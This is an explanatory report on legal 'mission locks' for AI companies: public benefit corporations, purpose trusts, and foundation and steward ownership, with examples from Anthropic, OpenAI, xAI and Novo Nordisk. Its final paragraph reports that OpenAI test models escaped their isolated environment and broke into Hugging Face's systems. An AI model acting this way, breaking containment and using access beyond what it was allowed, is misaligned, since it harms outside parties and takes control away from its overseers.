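# Legal mission locks for AI companies: benefit corporations, trusts and foundation ownership

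## What a mission lock is and which legal forms provide one

A mission lock is a legal arrangement that makes it hard for a company to abandon its stated purpose. Founders adopt one when they expect purpose and profit to conflict eventually and don't trust whoever is in charge by then, possibly themselves, to choose the purpose. The lock can be a clause in the company's founding document, a special share held by trustees, or a charitable foundation that controls the business. Most of these devices are older than the AI industry. They matter to it because OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, both say their mission is to make advanced AI benefit humanity, and both have built such devices into their structure.

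A motto without legal force is not a mission lock. Google featured "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 share offering, but Ortutay (2026) points out in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the words had no legal force. Critics have accused Google of abandoning the motto.

### Why investors' money strains a mission

Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, need far more money than donors could give them. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had closed its initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for a total of about $93.5 billion. Most people who buy shares on that scale want a return.

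Pressure to favor profit over the mission rarely requires a lawsuit. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, list the sources of pressure that legal scholars have identified. A company that will need more capital next year has to please potential investors. Large business partners and a founder the company cannot do without also have leverage. Employees paid partly in shares gain when the share price rises. According to what Fried and Reiter call the standard critique, these pressures lead anyone charged with defending the mission to do too little. The pressure may go unnoticed for years because the mission and profit often favor the same decisions. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that the real test comes if the public benefit "becomes costly".

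Fried and Reiter accept that danger and add the opposite one. Some companies give power to mission guardians, who are there to protect the mission and do not answer to investors. Fried and Reiter think these guardians can also do too much and harm both the investors and the mission. So a lock that holds is not necessarily a good one, though a lock that fails at the first expensive decision is useless.

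### The company law behind a lock

A company's shareholders elect a board of directors instead of running the company themselves. The board hires and fires the chief executive and approves the largest decisions, such as a merger. Control of a company therefore depends first on who can elect and remove its directors.

Directors owe fiduciary duties, the strict legal obligations of people who manage what belongs to others. They must inform themselves before they decide (the duty of care) and must not put their own interests ahead of the company's (the duty of loyalty). In a conventional corporation, both duties serve the financial interests of shareholders. Courts seldom second-guess an informed board with no conflict of interest, so even a conventional board can spend heavily on safety if it believes the spending will eventually pay off.

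The constraint tightens when someone offers to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Musk offered so much more than the directors' advisers thought the company was worth that, according to Gadinis, the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate. This slightly overstates the constraint, since Delaware courts have let boards reject high bids in favour of a long-term plan. But the plan must serve shareholders, and harm to the public is not a sufficient reason on its own for refusing a bid.

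An ordinary share combines a vote with a claim on profits. A company can create classes of shares that separate the two, which lets it sell a stake in its profits without changing who controls it. In 2025, 41% of US IPOs involved more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter cited by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

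Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure document for its IPO, sets out an unusually elaborate version with five classes of shares. The public buys Class A, which has one vote per share and a full claim on profits. Class N has the same claim on profits but almost no voting rights, and its holders are mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google. A company of the seven co-founders holds the single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters but no claim on profits. Employees get Class E, which lets them vote on a few matters, and a trust holds the single Class T share, which elects directors. The letters have no standard meaning. OpenAI's Class N confers control, because the nonprofit that holds it has the sole power to appoint the company's directors under the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025),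 a memorandum of understanding.

Founders usually separate voting rights from profit rights to keep control for themselves, and doing so doesn't oblige them to vote for a mission. The separation becomes a mission lock when the votes go to someone legally bound to the purpose. By itself, a share like Anthropic's Class F protects the mission only as long as the founders want to protect it.

All these rights are set out in the charter, the founding document a company files with the state (called a "certificate of incorporation" in Delaware). The charter also states the company's purpose and what each class of shares can do. In Delaware, the board must normally propose a charter amendment, and holders of a majority of the outstanding votes must then approve it. A company can make amendments harder by requiring a larger majority or the separate consent of one class. Without such a term, directors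 and shareholders who find the purpose inconvenient can vote to delete it.

A derivative suit is a claim that shareholders bring on the company's behalf. If directors breach their duties, the law treats the company as the injured party, and its board decides whether to sue. Because the directors would have to sue themselves, courts let shareholders bring the claim under certain conditions. Any damages go to the company. People who own no shares cannot bring such a suit, which usually excludes the people a mission is meant to help.

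### Five legal forms, and a certificate

Five main legal forms can provide a mission lock. They differ in whether they lock in the directors' duty, who holds the votes or where the profits go, and a company can combine several of them.

Delaware, where most large US companies incorporate, has offered the public benefit corporation (PBC) since 2013. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Lawyers call this the balancing requirement. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, the company must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted that benefit. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The PBC form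 locks only the directors' duty, so shareholders still elect the board and collect the profits unless the company arranges otherwise. Few listed companies use the form. Ortutay names the eyewear seller Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software developer Veeva Systems, all much smaller than the AI companies.

Most other US states have a similar form, the benefit corporation, which mostly follows a model statute. Delaware requires a specific benefit, while the model requires a general one, meaning a good effect on society and the environment overall. The model also requires the company to assess itself against an outside body's standard, which is optional in Delaware. xAI, Musk's AI company, took this form in Nevada in April 2023. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, xAI gave its purpose as "a material positive impact on society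 and the environment, taken as a whole". Like Delaware's form, a benefit corporation locks only the duty, and it is hard to name a decision that would clearly betray such a broad purpose.

People often confuse both forms with the B Corp, which is a private certificate rather than a legal form. It comes from B Lab, a nonprofit that scores companies on their social and environmental performance and charges them a fee. B Lab also promoted the model statute, and in many places it requires companies to write stakeholder duties into their charters before it will certify them. But a company can be a PBC without the certificate, and losing the certificate does not change its directors' legal duties.

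A purpose trust can protect a company's mission by holding a special class of shares with the right to elect some or all of the company's directors. Trustees usually hold and manage property for named beneficiaries, but in a purpose trust they manage it to carry out a purpose rather than to enrich anyone. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, describe the best-known example, which they helped design as Anthropic's outside lawyers. The company picked the first trustees, and sitting trustees were then to choose their successors, much as the directors of a nonprofit hospital do. Investors keep the profits. Because a purpose trust has no beneficiary who could sue a negligent trustee, its founders have to give that right to somebody else.

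Steward ownership is a looser term, more common in Europe, for arrangements that keep voting control with people tied to the company's purpose and separate that control from the right to profits. The stewards are often managers or employees. They cannot sell their votes to the highest bidder or leave them to their children. Investors can still buy a share of the profits, often up to a cap, but they get no control. Some companies give an independent foundation a "golden share", which lets it veto any change to these rules. Steward ownership locks the votes and, where there is a cap, part of the profits.

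Under foundation ownership, a foundation with no owners of its own controls the business, typically by holding most of the votes, and spends the dividends it receives on its charitable purpose. This locks both the foundation's votes and its share of the profits. The German engineering group Bosch and the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk are familiar examples. In OpenAI's variant, the foundation appoints the whole board but held only 26% of the shares after the October 2025 restructuring.

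Some of these companies have done well for generations, but their record may be weaker evidence about AI companies than it seems. Fried and Reiter observe that Bosch, like the clothing company Patagonia, has no profit-seeking outside investors for its guardians to disappoint. Novo Nordisk has such investors, but its foundation's mission closely matches their interests. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that combined outside investors with a mission sharply at odds with those investors' interests: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

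### What four AI companies have now

Two of the four companies below, OpenAI and Anthropic, have a mission lock. OpenAI's *Our structure* and the Anthropic filing describe their current arrangements, and the Future of Life Institute records the legal forms of the other two.

| Company | Legal form, December 2026 | Dates | Shares on a stock exchange? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delaware PBC under the control of a nonprofit foundation | Since 28 October 2025 | No |
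| Anthropic | Delaware PBC, with a trust that elects part of the board | PBC since its founding in 2021; trust since 2023 | Yes, since November 2026 |
| xAI | No benefit status; part of SpaceX | Benefit corporation from April 2023 to May 2024; part of SpaceX since February 2026 | Through SpaceX, since June 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Conventional for-profit business within Google | Google bought DeepMind in 2014 | Through Google's parent, Alphabet |

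OpenAI is preparing to list but has not yet done so. It disclosed a confidential filing in June, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026). Kitson's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, gave that timing in early November. By 1 December, OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027 and had cut the sum it hoped to raise privately beforehand from $30 billion to at most $20 billion because investors were less interested than it had expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). The date matters legally because the Delaware Code lets the holders of a much smaller stake sue over the balancing requirement once a large PBC has listed.

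### Four checks

The name of a company's legal form is little help in judging whether its mission lock would hold. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware PBCs, but different people choose their directors. Judging a particular lock requires answering four questions.

1. What must the directors do? There is a large gap between a duty to put the mission first and a duty to weigh it against other things.
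2. Who can enforce that in court? This depends on standing, the legal right to bring a particular lawsuit, and also on whether anybody who has standing would want to use it.
3. Who appoints the directors? A board that owes its seats to investors has reason to listen to them, whatever its formal duty.
4. Who can remove the guardians or change the rules? A large enough group of shareholders may be able to do it without the guardians' consent, and could then undo the rest of the lock as well.

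## Checking the directors' duty and who can sue over it

The balancing requirement is a single sentence in section 365(a) of the Delaware Code. It doesn't weight or rank the three interests directors must balance, which are shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people affected and the stated public benefit. An AI company's board could comply either by holding back a model for a year of safety testing or by releasing it on schedule after considering the risks.

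Section 365(b), the safe harbour, makes this duty easy to meet. Directors have satisfied their duties to the company and its shareholders if their decision was informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The last condition excludes only decisions that no sensible person would approve. The conditions don't require directors to strike a good balance or advance the mission.

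Section 365(c) protects directors' personal assets. A Delaware charter can free directors from damages for carelessness (exculpation), but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Section 365(c) prevents plaintiffs from arguing that a director who ignored the mission acted in bad faith, unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. Owning the company's shares does not create a conflict merely because the company is a PBC, so a director with a fortune in stock can vote for a lucrative release and still count as disinterested. Exculpation covers only damages, so a court could still order a board to reverse a decision if the plaintiffs had got past the safe harbour.

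Section 366 requires the two-yearly statement to shareholders to cover the objectives the board has set, the standards it has chosen for measuring progress, the facts about results, and its own assessment of them. Experts told Ortutay that Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it benefits society. Delaware doesn't require the company to publish the statement, though the company's charter or bylaws can. At a listed company with many thousands of shareholders, the statement would probably become public anyway.

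### Who can sue, and how large a stake they need

Customers, employees and members of the public cannot sue a PBC's directors for neglecting their balancing duty unless they own enough shares. Under section 365(b), directors owe no duty to people on account of their interest in the public benefit, and section 367 allows only shareholders with a large enough stake to bring a case. An employee who thinks the company is about to release a dangerous model would need that stake to sue. State attorneys general supervise charities, including OpenAI's foundation, but the PBC statute gives them no role in enforcing the balancing duty.

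Plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they sue. If the shares trade on a national exchange, a stake worth $2 million is enough whenever that is less than 2%. For very large companies the difference is enormous:

- **A private PBC worth $1.5 trillion:** 2% × $1.5 trillion = $30 billion.
- **Anthropic at its IPO price:** $2 million ÷ $83 = about 24,100 shares.

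At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, going public therefore cuts the required stake by a factor of 15,000. The number of shares needed also falls as the share price rises. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) gives an opening price of $111.50, at which about 17,900 shares would have been enough. A small pension fund or a few long-serving employees could own that many. Only the largest investors could assemble the $30 billion stake needed without a listing, and they are unlikely to object that a company puts too much weight on profit.

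OpenAI's foundation is an exception, since its stake is far above 2%. But it also appoints the company's directors and can act without a court. It might also be reluctant to sue, because most of its directors would be suing themselves. According to Fried and Reiter, it has put all but one of them on the company's board.

The threshold now applies to more kinds of lawsuit. The 2019 version of section 367 of the Delaware Code, *Derivative suits* (2019), let shareholders with the required stake bring a derivative suit but did not mention other actions, so someone with a single share could arguably sue directly, in their own name. The current text applies the threshold to "any individual, derivative or any other type of action".

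Derivative plaintiffs must normally also have owned shares when the board made the decision they are challenging, so a campaign group can't buy $2 million of stock afterwards and bring a derivative suit. Plaintiffs must also ask the board to sue or show that asking would be pointless, which is hard when most directors are independent.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust probably could not sue alone, though this is an inference from the text and no court has ruled on the point. The trust's single Class T share is far less than 2% of the billions of shares outstanding. The share would therefore need a market value of at least $2 million, but it has no market price and, under Anthropic's filing, no economic rights. A buyer might pay far more than $2 million for the power to elect most of the board, but it is unclear whether that would count as "market value" in a rule about listed shares. The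 trust could join other shareholders whose combined stake is large enough. It could also remove the directors it elected, which would be quicker than a lawsuit.

### The first court ruling

On 29 July 2026, Judge Cook of the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's trial court for company disputes, dismissed a suit by shareholders of MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. The ruling, *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, addressed the duties of PBC directors. There had been no direct case law on those duties until then, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco).

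MPower's loan agreements required it to hold at least $17 million in cash by 31 January 2025, and it needed money urgently. Two investment funds, Tilden Park and King Street, already held nearly $109 million of its debt and 25.5% of its common stock. They first offered $15 million. The day before the deadline, they raised this to $20 million and asked for the right to convert the old debt into shares at $2.04 each, a price later raised to $2.25. Shares had cost $15.50 in MPower's last funding round, in 2021. Conversion would give the funds nearly 85% of the company.

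The board referred the proposal to a committee of three independent directors, who hired their own lawyers and financial adviser. MPower's chief executive and a company lawyer recommended a shareholder vote, and holders of more than half the shares asked for one. The committee approved the deal without a vote. Shareholders with nearly 30% of the stock then sued the committee for breach of duty and the two funds for aiding the breach. Their stake was almost 15 times the minimum that section 367 requires for standing.

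They relied partly on *Revlon*, a 1986 case under which directors who sell control of a conventional company must seek the best price for shareholders. Cook held that PBC directors have no such duty, because pursuing price alone conflicts with their duty to balance. He didn't decide whether courts should examine a PBC's sale more closely than its ordinary decisions, by checking whether the directors' balancing was within a reasonable range, because the safe harbour was enough to dismiss the case.

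The plaintiffs had conceded that the committee was disinterested and that they had no facts showing gross negligence. They complained that the adviser had not searched hard enough for a better deal and, for instance, had not approached the student lender Sallie Mae. Cook found this insufficient even under the stricter form of review, because a better deal concerned only the shareholders' money and the plaintiffs had alleged nothing about whether the directors informed themselves on the other two interests. Cook equated the safe harbour's last condition with the old legal test for waste, which a deal fails only if the company gets essentially nothing in return, and MPower had received badly needed cash.

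The plaintiffs didn't argue until a later brief that the committee had done no balancing at all. Plaintiffs can't add allegations in a brief, and these plaintiffs had no evidence for the claim. They could have asked to inspect the company's records before suing but didn't.

Nobody in the case argued that MPower had abandoned its students. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes that the complaint used the words "public benefit" only once, to describe what kind of company MPower was. The ruling is therefore strong evidence that investors will struggle to punish a PBC board for accepting too little money, but weaker evidence about suits to defend a mission. A better-prepared plaintiff could obtain the board's minutes and allege from the start that the board neglected the mission.

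That plaintiff would face the same safe harbour, though, and Cook suggests in a footnote to the opinion that section 365(c) may defeat a damages claim even against directors who never attempted to balance, provided they had no conflict of interest. He did not settle the point because the defendants hadn't raised it. Reed Smith's *Decision of First Impression* emphasises that the safe harbour also protects outsiders. If the law treats the directors as having met their duties, nobody can be liable for helping to breach them. An investor who pressed an AI company's board to drop a safety commitment would normally be safe from such a claim if the board's decision qualified for the safe harbour.

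Morrison Foerster also reads Cook as hinting that directors could defend themselves by showing they had considered any one of the three interests. Such a rule would leave little of the balancing requirement, because nearly every board considers shareholders' financial interests. The passage may only criticize a complaint that omitted two of the interests. Delaware's Supreme Court could settle the question later. For now, the firm advises boards to record how they weighed all three. This is sensible, but such a record would also help a board that had given the mission little real weight.

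### Nevada's version, and how xAI left it

The model statute for benefit corporations creates a type of lawsuit called a benefit enforcement proceeding. It covers failure to pursue the public benefit, breach of a director's duty, and failure to publish the required report. Nevada, where xAI registered, enacted a version in the *Benefit Corporations* chapter of the Nevada Revised Statutes.

| | Delaware PBC | Nevada benefit corporation |
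|---|---|---|
| Directors' duty | Balance three interests | Consider seven factors, with no required priority |
| Report | To shareholders, at least every two years | To shareholders and on the company's website, every year, using an outside standard |
| Who can sue | Holders of 2% of the shares, or of $2 million worth if the company is listed and that is less | The company; holders of 2% of a class; any director; owners of 5% of a parent company; anyone the articles or bylaws authorise |
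| Vote to end benefit status | Majority of the outstanding votes, under general company law | Two-thirds of every class |

A single director's right to sue is valuable for a mission lock because a dissenter could take the rest of the board to court without owning a share. A Nevada company's articles can also authorise an outsider to sue, such as a safety nonprofit or a trust like Anthropic's. Delaware's PBC statute has no equivalent. But ordinary shareholders of a huge listed company would find it harder to sue in Nevada, which lacks Delaware's $2 million alternative to the 2% stake.

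A successful plaintiff in Nevada would mainly get a court order to comply. Neither the company nor its directors owe damages for failing to create a public benefit, although the court can make the defendant pay the plaintiff's legal costs if the failure had no justification.

Nevada's statute does not give the attorney general independent standing to sue a benefit corporation that drifts from its mission, although the Future of Life Institute reports that it does. The statute allows a benefit enforcement proceeding "only" by the people it lists, who do not include the attorney general, and it bars any other kind of suit over the public benefit. A company could still authorise the attorney general in its articles to bring a proceeding, and the state could still pursue the company for something else, such as fraud.

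xAI's brief time as a benefit corporation shows how little these rules may matter when the owners want to leave. The company gave up the status in May 2024, while Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. The change attracted so little notice that in May 2025 Musk's own lawyer still described xAI in court filings as a public benefit corporation. A summary of CNBC's reporting on Dailymotion adds that xAI never published the impact reports expected of such a company. If its financial year ended in December, its first report would normally have fallen due in late April 2024, only weeks before it dropped the status. Shareholders with 2% of a class could have sued over a missing report, but members of the public could not.

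Nevada's two-thirds vote is an obstacle only when shareholders disagree, because holders of two-thirds of every class can vote to drop benefit corporation status. Delaware's requirement is lower. In 2020 the state removed its two-thirds rule for dropping PBC status, so the ordinary majority for a charter amendment is now enough unless the charter requires more.

A company can also keep its benefit corporation status and rewrite its stated public benefit. Willison (2026) compared Anthropic's corporate documents and found that in its 2021 filing the company promised to develop AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", while later versions have "the long term benefit of humanity". The newer wording arguably suits a safety mission better, so the change is not evidence of mission drift, but it shows that the purpose directors must weigh can be amended.

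### Freedom to refuse profit, and freedom to pursue it

Before Anthropic's listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that its PBC status could lead some investors to discount the stock. Anthropic still sold its shares above the planned range of $70 to $78. This doesn't prove that the status had no effect on the price, because nobody can observe what shares in an otherwise identical conventional company would have sold for. Investors have had time to get used to the form, though. The law firm Weil counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that have listed or plan to. Investors' tolerance of the form makes sense if they expect directors to use their freedom sparingly.

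Defenders of the form value that freedom most when a bidder offers a high price. Gadinis told Ortutay that a public benefit charter is meant to spare directors the position Twitter's board was in when Musk made his offer. Some lawyers call PBC status a "sweet pill", a defence against buyers who offer more money but won't support the mission. The MPower ruling strengthens that view. Simmerman and colleagues conclude from it that an informed and disinterested board with a rational purpose should have "significant protection and flexibility". Simmerman helped design Anthropic's trust and so isn't neutral, but the statute and the ruling both support the conclusion.

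The objection is that the same protection covers a board that abandons the mission for profit. Goldblatt, in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, argues that Delaware designed the PBC for ordinary businesses that wanted to add a social purpose, and so shielded directors who departed from the original goal of profit. OpenAI's original goal was its mission, which it pursued under a nonprofit's control, so the law now shields its directors if they depart from that mission.

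Goldblatt argues that exculpation makes this worse because it protects directors from liability for the decisions that a mission-driven company most needs to police. Since the mission is to benefit everyone, a court also has no benchmark for judging whether the directors gave it enough weight against a profit motive that the law now accepts. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's restructuring, similarly argued before the restructuring went through that the new company's directors would no longer have a primary duty to advance the charitable mission.

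The charter can fix some of this. Section 365(c) lets a company provide that a failure to balance does count as bad faith or disloyalty, which would expose its directors to damages again. A company can also choose not to exculpate its directors. OpenAI has gone beyond the statute on safety and security, where, according to Fried and Reiter, its directors must ignore investors entirely. That partly answers Goldblatt, since the mission still comes first on those matters. On everything else, such as who gets access to the technology and at what price, the directors may put the mission ahead of profit but do not have to.

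A stricter duty might not have held either. In *Public Benefit and Private Profit*, written before OpenAI's conversion, Jones points out that OpenAI was already a charity legally obliged to serve the public when it decided it could not raise enough capital in that form. Jones expects profit-seekers to tolerate a public purpose only while money is plentiful. That may be too pessimistic as a general rule, and Jones accepts that even very large profits can be compatible with public benefit. But OpenAI's history suggests that a company under enough financial pressure will try to change a duty it finds too expensive.

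Goldblatt doubts that legal form decides much in a crisis. When the US Department of Defense confronted Anthropic in February 2026, Anthropic resisted at great commercial risk. OpenAI, which had more elaborate mission controls, did not visibly resist the government's demands. Goldblatt attributes the difference to the conviction of Anthropic's leaders. We can't separate the effect of leaders from that of legal structure using one episode at two companies, but Delaware's balancing requirement would probably have permitted either response.

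## Checking who holds the votes: foundations and steward ownership

The balancing requirement lets a board decide most hard questions either way, so the outcome depends heavily on who picks the board. Under foundation ownership, a foundation elects the company's directors at the shareholders' meeting, as any majority shareholder would, and the foundation's own directors usually choose their successors. Nobody can buy the foundation or vote its directors out for earning too little. Supervision of the foundation, if there is any, comes from a state authority.

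Enterprise foundations, which own businesses, are common in northern Europe. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) cites an estimate that Denmark's roughly 1,400 enterprise foundations account for 5–10% of the country's economic activity and more than 70% of its stock market value. Much of the stock market figure came from one company, Novo Nordisk.

### How a foundation runs Novo Nordisk

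The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns its shares through an investment company, Novo Holdings. Novo Holdings' *Annual Results 2025* gives its stake in Novo Nordisk as 28.1% of the shares and 77.3% of the votes. The gap comes from unlisted A shares, which carry ten times as many votes as the B shares that the public can buy, according to Novo Nordisk's *Ownership and share model*. The two percentages imply that A shares make up about 24.1% of the capital and that the foundation owns another 4% in B shares. Counting one vote per B share:

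- **All votes per 100 shares:** (24.1 × 10) + 75.9 = 316.9
- **The foundation's votes:** (24.1 × 10) + 4 = 245
- **The foundation's share of the votes:** 245 ÷ 316.9 = 77.3%

Other investors own almost three-quarters of the company, but the foundation can still outvote them every time. The foundation's articles forbid it to sell the A shares and, according to the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Apply for grants*, require it to keep a controlling interest. So the foundation can't sell control to a high bidder, however much good it could do with the money.

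The Danish Business Authority supervises foundations like this one. It can demand information and remove foundation directors who prove unfit, and it must approve changes to a foundation's articles. It checks that a foundation obeys the law and its own articles, and leaves business strategy to the people running the company.

In 2025 the foundation used its votes to replace most of Novo Nordisk's board. The company had lost ground to Eli Lilly in the American market for weight-loss drugs, and its share price had fallen sharply. The foundation wanted to replace more directors, and sooner, than the chair, Helge Lund, would accept. In October, Lund and six other independent directors announced that they would leave. A special shareholders' meeting on 14 November elected their replacements, including Lars Rebien Sørensen, the foundation's chair and a former chief executive of the company, who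 took Lund's place.

The foundation therefore has real power over the board, and using it took less than a month. But its complaint was commercial. BioSpace reported that Novo Holdings' assets lost 34% of their value that year, which the company blamed mainly on Novo Nordisk's shares. Nobody has seen this foundation overrule a board to stop a profitable product, and it would seldom have a reason to. Fried and Reiter point out that one of its four objectives is to give the company a stable basis, and the other three are to fund research, hospitals and good causes, which requires dividends.

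State officials who supervise charitable trusts can have goals other than the trust's mission. In 2002 the charitable trust that controls the Hershey chocolate company tried to sell it. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, was worried about jobs in the town of Hershey and got a court to halt the sale. The trust's mission was to support a school for poor children, and a sale might well have served the school by diversifying the trust's investments.

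### Patagonia and the golden share

In September 2022 Yvon Chouinard, the founder of Patagonia, and his family gave away the clothing company, then worth about $3 billion. All the voting shares, 2% of the total, went to the Patagonia Purpose Trust, whose trustees choose the directors but have almost no claim on the profits. The other 98% went to the Holdfast Collective, an environmental nonprofit, which has no say in choosing the directors because its shares carry no votes. Patagonia expected to pay Holdfast the profit left over after reinvestment, about $100 million a year.

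The right to sue the trustees of a purpose trust generally belongs to an enforcer named in the trust document or appointed by a court. Members of the Chouinard family and their advisers oversee Patagonia's trust, so for now the mission lock depends largely on the people who created it. Holdfast may provide a second check, because Patagonia is a California benefit corporation and California lets any shareholder, apparently even one without votes, bring a benefit enforcement proceeding. Holdfast would risk its own income by bringing one.

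A golden share is a lighter device. Ecosia, a German search engine that spends its profits on planting trees, gave one to the Purpose Foundation in 2018. The share carries 1% of the votes, no profits, and a veto over a sale of the company or a change to its steward-ownership rules. If managers tried to sell anyway, the foundation could ask a court to enforce the veto. But the foundation can only block those decisions. It can't dismiss a chief executive who neglects the mission. At an AI company, the most dangerous decision might be to release a model. A veto like Ecosia's wouldn't cover that, so the golden share would have to include releases explicitly.

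American founders have copied the Danish model less often, partly because of tax law. Since 1969, a private foundation and its insiders, such as large donors and their families, have generally been unable to hold more than 20% of a company's voting shares between them. The limit rises to 35% if unrelated people control the company. A foundation over the limit pays a tax of 10% of the excess shares' value, and 200% if it still doesn't sell them.

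Congress added an exception in 2018 for cases like Newman's Own, the food company that the actor Paul Newman left to his foundation. The foundation must own all the voting shares and must not have bought them. The company must give its operating profits to charity, apart from reasonable reserves, and must run independently of the donor's family. A company that depends on investors' money could hardly meet those terms.

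Patagonia avoided the limit because Holdfast is a "social welfare" organisation, a kind of nonprofit that may spend money on politics, rather than a private foundation. OpenAI's foundation avoids the limit because it has the tax status of a public charity.

### What the research on foundation-owned firms measured

Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School has studied foundation-owned companies since the 1990s. In 2004 he and Caspar Rose found that those on the Copenhagen stock exchange performed at least as well as the other companies listed there. Standard theory predicts that they will do badly, because nobody with money at stake is watching the managers. Later work by Thomsen and colleagues found that foundation-owned companies change owners and managers less often, borrow less and survive longer. Advocates of steward ownership often quote this research's finding that about 60% of foundation-owned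 companies survive for 40 years, compared with about 10% of others.

Hwang and Lund theorize that such companies do well because a purpose can serve some of the functions of shareholders. It gives managers a goal and motivates employees, and outsiders who care about it will complain when the company strays. They add that a purpose works best when it is authentic and specific. A Danish foundation that funds diabetes research has a specific purpose, while OpenAI's "benefits all of humanity" is much vaguer.

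I'd be wary of the survival figures.

Founders usually hand a company to a foundation once it is established and profitable, so these companies were likely to outlive the average before any foundation was involved. Their survival is also partly a result of the ownership rules, since takeovers end many companies' independence and a foundation that must keep control can't agree to one.

The evidence applies poorly to AI companies for two further reasons. Most of the companies studied funded their growth from their own profits, so their foundations rarely had to please new investors. The studies also measured profit and survival, and a company can be profitable and long-lived while neglecting its mission.

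Henry Hansmann and Thomsen's study of more than a hundred Danish foundation-owned companies is relevant to OpenAI. They found better financial results where there was more "managerial distance", meaning more separation between the people running the foundation and the people running the business. They suggest that a foundation board judges a company more objectively when it doesn't also manage the company.

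### OpenAI's foundation after October 2025

OpenAI's nonprofit was prepared to give up its voting control, and it kept that control only because state officials intervened. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the nonprofit into a large shareholder without control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) confirms that this plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. According to Fried and Reiter, OpenAI proposed the change partly because the Japanese investor SoftBank had made new funding conditional on OpenAI removing its cap on investors' profits. The attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it operates, both had authority over the change. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

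The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new PBC and a warrant for more shares if the company reaches a set valuation. Microsoft held 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Later share sales may have diluted the Foundation's percentage, but it has the majority of the votes in director elections as long as it owns a single Class N share. Holders of two-thirds of the other shares can remove up to a third of the directors in any twelve months, but the Foundation then picks the replacements.

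The attorneys general imposed conditions on OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026) counted 20 and checked in September how well OpenAI was meeting them. The table lists those that matter most for control.

| Condition | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| The Foundation alone appoints the PBC's directors | In force |
| The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell or merge material assets, or create new shares that vote on directors | No known breach |
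| The Foundation gives the attorneys general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or mission, or to weaker Class N rights | No known case |
| The Foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release | Two formal requests for delay |
| Within a year, a second director sits only on the Foundation's board | Met, apparently, by an appointment that month |
| The PBC gives the Foundation the staff and resources it needs | No known staff dedicated to oversight |
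| The PBC publishes a yearly report on progress towards the mission | First report due around the end of October |

The two boards overlap almost completely. At first Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. In July 2026 David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY joined both boards, the OpenAI Foundation announced. Both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain. In September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI, to its board and its safety committee, but he is only a non-voting observer at the PBC. Counting these appointments, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also direct the company they are supposed to supervise, which leaves very little managerial distance between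 the two.

The Foundation also has a large financial interest in the company's success. Not For Private Gain values the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion. That stake funds the Foundation's grants, so a director who votes to hold back a lucrative model is also reducing the Foundation's budget.

### The safety committee's veto

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee reviews how the PBC develops and deploys models, and can demand changes or block a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay, that its requests for more data had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back. His testimony is the best public evidence that the veto works, though nobody outside OpenAI knows which models he meant or how long the delays lasted.

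That July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 AI agents took part, according to Not For Private Gain, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. Staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it.

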